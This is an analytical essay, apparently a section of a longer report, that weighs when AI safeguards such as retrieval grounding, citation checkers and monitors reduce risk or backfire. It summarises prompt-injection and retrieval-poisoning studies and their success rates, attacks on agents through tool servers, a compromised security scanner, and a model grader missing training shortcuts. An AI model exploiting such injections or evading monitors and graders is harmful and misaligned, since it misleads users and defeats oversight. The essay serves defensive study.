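### Readers who stop checking, and errors that cost more

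An error matters to a customer only if she acts on it. Suppose readers of the invented chatbot catch half of its errors before grounding but only a tenth afterwards, because the citations reassure them. Without grounding, 10 percent of answers are then wrong and uncaught. With grounding, the share is 0.9 × (0.08 + 0.276a), which reaches 10 percent when a is about 0.11, so the break-even value of a falls from 43 to 11 percent. If readers had caught more than 64 percent of errors before grounding, it would do net harm even without attackers.

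The reader experiments don't support such a steep fall. In one, adding sources raised the share of people who rejected a wrong answer from 21.8 to 31.8 percent. With those rates, the break-even share rises to 54 percent. But that experiment used only genuine sources, and it didn't count people who would have checked elsewhere without a link.

Attackers also choose errors that cost more. Let w be the cost of a successful attack, measured in ordinary errors. The expected cost per question is then e₁ + a·s·(w − e₁), and

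a* = (e₀ − e₁) / (s·(w − e₁))

With w = 10, the invented chatbot breaks even at 4 percent of questions, or at 1 percent if readers also relax as described. The same reasoning applies to the thousand banks, where retrieval cut the error rate from 5 to 0.1 percent but every remaining error gave a fraudster's number. Retrieval leaves customers better off overall unless reaching the fraudster is more than 50 times as bad as getting an ordinary wrong number.

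### How many questions attackers reach

The least known of these numbers is a. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) made the nearest measurement in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses in a public archive for almost 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injections, reviewed the matches, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. A chatbot that read ten pages at random for each question would encounter an injection roughly once every 12,000 questions.

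Site operators had written four fifths of these injections, and common aims were to protect a site's content from AI systems or to detect bots. Most were not attacks on the chatbot's user. The injections also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8 percent, for smaller models reading plain text. When the page's structure was preserved, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 percent.

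This is a poor substitute for a. Khodayari and colleagues counted commands, but SearchGEO found that false evidence works far better than commands. They also counted pages instead of questions, and a search engine doesn't pick pages at random. An attacker needs only the pages that rank for the question he is targeting. Attackers seem unlikely to reach 43 percent of all questions, but they could reach a large share of shopping questions, where every seller has a reason to publish flattering pages.

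### When a second component must also fail

The formulas so far apply when grounding replaces the model's memory. If a checker or monitor instead works alongside the old component, the risk depends on how the two are connected. Suppose the old component fails in 10 percent of cases and the new one in 5 percent.

| How the two are connected | Failure rate if failures are independent | If they overlap completely |
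|---|---|---|
| Harm requires both to fail | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Either failure is enough | 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145 | 0.10 |
| The new one replaces the old | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The same component can thus cut the failure rate from 10 percent to 0.5 percent or raise it to 14.5 percent. When overlap is complete, the checker fails only on cases where the old component also fails. It then misses half of the old component's errors, and the combined failure rate is 5 percent, ten times what multiplying the two rates gives.

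Even a partial overlap in failures limits how much adding checkers can reduce risk. In a NASA presentation, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) says common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. If each of several identical parts fails 10 percent of the time, and a tenth of those failures hit every part at once, two parts fail together about 1.8 percent of the time, three 1.07 percent and four 1.01 percent. Adding more parts cannot bring the rate below 1 percent. Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, though using AI models from different developers helps less than one would hope.

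Retrieved passages often belong in the table's second row. When Dahal and Xiong planted five texts per question on HotpotQA, the attacker's answer appeared in 96 responses. They then gave the model one planted text at a time along with the genuine passages, and in all 96 cases a single planted text was enough to produce the attacker's answer.

### Sagan on safeguards that backfire

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the plants less secure. His first reason is that an added component can disable all the others (passages quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*). An extra jet engine can keep a plane flying when the others have stopped, but it can also catch fire and destroy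 them. Similarly, an extra guard at a nuclear plant could be working for the attackers.

Sagan's illustration assumes that 40 percent of engine failures are of the destructive kind. Suppose, unrealistically, that each engine fails on 10 percent of flights and that one working engine is enough. With n engines, the chance of a crash is

1 − (0.96ⁿ − 0.06ⁿ)

This comes to 10 percent with one engine, 8.2 with two, 11.5 with three and 15.1 with four. Adding a second engine makes the plane safer, but adding a third makes it more dangerous than with one. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

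Sagan's other two reasons are that people take less care when they know others are also checking (social shirking) and take more risks when they feel protected (overcompensation). He attributes the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger to overcompensation. Four managers at the company that made the booster rockets had wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after an official reminded them that each joint had a backup seal, but the cold had weakened both seals.

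An operator who gives an agent more freedom because a monitor is running may be making the managers' mistake. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) adds that dedicated workers defeat any safeguard that gets in their way, for example by propping open a locked door. Developers might similarly bypass a tool filter that blocks 7.7 percent of legitimate results.

Sagan's argument depends on how strong these effects are, as Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn keeps the 15 percent but has each new guard multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. Counting the force as effective if at least one guard does the job, the two rules give:

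| Guards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 15 points | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| Multiply by 0.85 | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 91% |

The collapse at six guards comes entirely from the subtraction, which Bunn considers the less plausible rule. He also gives reasons why guards might be more effective in a larger force. A larger force can require two people for every critical task, and one traitor among twenty does less damage than one among five. No public data showed which effects were stronger, so he proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that plants already staged.

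Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) turns Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer simulation. Infiltrators among the guards made the system backfire, and shirking made the backfire worse. Overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to one. Because Ghaffarzadegan built the model from Sagan's hypotheses, it can test whether they produce the results Sagan predicted, but not how strong the mechanisms are at a real plant.

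Sagan therefore gives good reasons to test whether a safeguard will backfire, but not to expect that it will. The first of his three mechanisms has the clearest parallel in grounding, because attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner, much as they might recruit a guard.

### Littlewood and Wright on evidence that lowers confidence

A second line of evidence can also give people less reason for confidence, even when it is favourable. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, consider an expert judging whether a safety system fails less than once in a thousand uses. One line of evidence is a long series of tests without a failure, but the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each result was correct, may be wrong. The other is a verification that the program meets its specification, but the specification may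 be wrong. These doubts are linked, because someone who misunderstood the task when writing the specification has probably misjudged the test results too.

In one of their calculations, the expert's confidence in the system changes as follows:

| | Without verification | Program passes verification |
|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 0.8001 | 0.9659 |
| 10,006 tests, no failures | 0.9996 | 0.9671 |

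Each line of evidence raises confidence on its own. But adding verification after the tests lowers confidence from 0.9996 to 0.9671, which makes the remaining doubt almost 90 times as large.

If the oracle works, 10,006 successful tests have almost ruled out a bad program. Nearly all the expert's remaining doubt is that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, in which case the model assumes that any program passes verification. If they are right, only a perfect program is likely to pass, and the expert thinks perfect programs are very rare. So a pass is much more likely if the specification and the oracle are both wrong than if they are right.

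A citation checker could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a fraudster has planted 1 percent of the pages that a chatbot cites for phone numbers. The checker tests whether the number in the answer appears on the cited page. It passes every answer that cites a planted page, because those pages are tidy, but only half of those that cite genuine pages, because it can't read the tables in the rest. About 2 percent of the answers that pass therefore cite planted pages, twice the share before checking. A pass lowers confidence in a claim only when false claims are more likely to pass than true ones.

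That condition may seldom hold. Littlewood and Wright concede that some beliefs in their example, such as near certainty that the specification is correct, seem unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would hold them. With other values, two lines of evidence that each left a doubt of 0.12 together reduced it to 0.045. That is a substantial gain, but smaller than multiplying the two doubts would suggest (0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 0.014). Littlewood and Wright also searched for a case where adding tests to a successful verification lowered confidence, and found none.

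They write that a system with a second, different channel is always more reliable than either channel alone, but that arguments have no such guarantee. The guarantee for systems assumes that the second channel can't damage the first, an assumption that fails in Sagan's example of the burning engine.

### The cases by the four questions

Arrows in the table run from the situation without the measure to the situation with it.

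| Case | Relied on | Needed to corrupt it | Ordinary errors | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning web traffic | Browser's checks → scanner's checks | Flaw in the browser → for some scanners, a homemade certificate | Malware stopped: no data | 26.5–65.7% of intercepted connections less secure; attacks: no data |
| Trivy | Developer's systems → those and the scanner's maker | Break-in at one developer → one stolen token for thousands of pipelines | Flaws caught: no data | At least one publishing token stolen; total unknown |
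| Certificate logs | Authorities → authorities, logs and people who read them | Weakest authority → the same, plus at least two logs to stay hidden | No data | Discovery after seven weeks → about a day if someone looks |
| Document collections | Training data → documents and retriever | 250 documents for a crude backdoor → one to five texts | No data in the attack studies | 91–99% success with five texts, 35–42% with one |
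| Live web search | Training data → search ranking and page authors | As above → one page in a data void | 60% → 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0–31.4% success once planted pages rank |
| Google's AI Overviews | Reader's choice of page → Gemini's choice and summary | No data | 11% of facts or 52.9% of medical statements unsupported; no earlier figure | No data |
| Legal research tools | GPT-4's training → closed database and the tool's reading of it | Public text → access to the publisher's database | 43% → 17–33% hallucinated | No data |
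| Links shown to readers | Reader's own checks → the link, if she opens it | Her bank card → one page that agrees with the false answer | Wrong answers accepted: 78.2% → 68.2% | No data |
| Agents' tools | Model's memory → whoever runs the tool | Training data → one server or registry entry | No general figure | Rostamzadeh and colleagues: 69.5% success, 42.7% with their defence |
| Lean proofs | Expert readers → kernel and formal statement | An error readers miss → a kernel bug or misleading definition | No error rates | One known false proof in July 2026 |
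| Model graders | Experts and answer keys → the grader | No data | Best graders agree with people (κ 0.78–0.82) as people do with each other (0.80) | No attacker, but unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4% in one training run |
| Monitors | Training and human supervision → the same, plus the monitor | No data | No miss rate from everyday use | No data |

Accidental errors fell in each of the few cases where researchers compared a system with and without retrieval. The figures for attacks mostly describe what happens once an attacker is in place. No row has a value for a, and no row has e₀, e₁ and s from the same model on the same questions. Live web search comes closest, but its hallucination and attack tests used different questions.

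Filling the gaps would take an experiment in which a model answers the same questions with and without grounding, each time with and without an attack. The results should include all four error rates, because differences alone can mislead, as Dahal and Xiong found in a similar test of defences. On HotpotQA, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of the 100 poisoned responses both with and without the defence TrustRAG. The difference between clean and poisoned responses fell from 43 to 31 percentage points only because that answer appeared in 29 clean responses with TrustRAG, compared with 17 without it.

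### Which properties separate gains from losses

Twelve cases that happen to be well documented can't prove a general rule, but they can show that a proposed rule is wrong, because a property that separates gains from losses shouldn't have obvious counterexamples.

The size of the trusted component doesn't reliably predict whether total risk falls. Lean's small kernel is the strongest component in the table, but a legal database is enormous and still reduced hallucinations, and a one-line mistake made Goldbach's conjecture trivial. A small component is easier to examine, which matters most when it has to stop a determined attacker on its own.

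Checkers are much more effective when their errors are independent. Nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones because they shared errors, while a separately written Lean kernel caught every bug that one search found in the official kernel. But independence doesn't protect against a component that can do damage by itself. Trivy stole developers' secrets even though its faults were unrelated to those in the code it scanned.

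For retrieval, the best dividing line is who can write to the component. Strangers can publish on the open web but can't add cases to Westlaw, so the attacks that worked well on open collections have no easy route into a closed one. But restricted access isn't enough on its own. Few people could release a new version of Trivy, yet the attackers needed only one stolen token. Open access isn't always a weakness either. Certificate logs accept entries from many organisations, and they are useful because a false entry stays there for all to see.

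Making failures visible helps in almost every case. Agents reported a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when a tool returned an error message, but in only about 44 percent when it returned a believable false result. Trivy's users saw a normal scan while the script stole their credentials. Similarly, with MCPoison, a flaw in some programming tools, agents kept trusting a tool configuration that the user had approved, even after someone had changed what it ran, according to Rostamzadeh and colleagues.

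Models are poor at judging whether they have been misled. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers to questions about consumer technology from 0 to 1. When an attack had succeeded, the models' ratings of their own answers averaged 0.61, while another model that had no information about the attack rated the same answers 0.30. When the attack had failed, the two ratings were close, at 0.80 and 0.75.

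For visibility to help, someone must also look and know what to do next. Brooker (2019) says that backup components in computer systems are useful only if the system can reliably tell which ones are healthy. If a chatbot's memory and a retrieved page give different phone numbers, the mismatch shows that there is a problem but not which number is wrong.

Certificate logs and traffic scanners look alike except that only the logs kept the old safeguard. The logs left the certificate authorities' checks in place, so an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to defeat both the checks and the logs. Traffic scanners replaced the browser's check of the website with their own, which was often worse.

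Trivy is harder to classify because it replaced nothing, yet its access to secrets still gave attackers a way in. Without that access, a corrupted scanner would have deprived the developer of little more than its warnings, and an attacker would still have had to get past her other defences. A few lines in the developer's own configuration can therefore determine whether a scanner belongs in the first or second row of the failure table.
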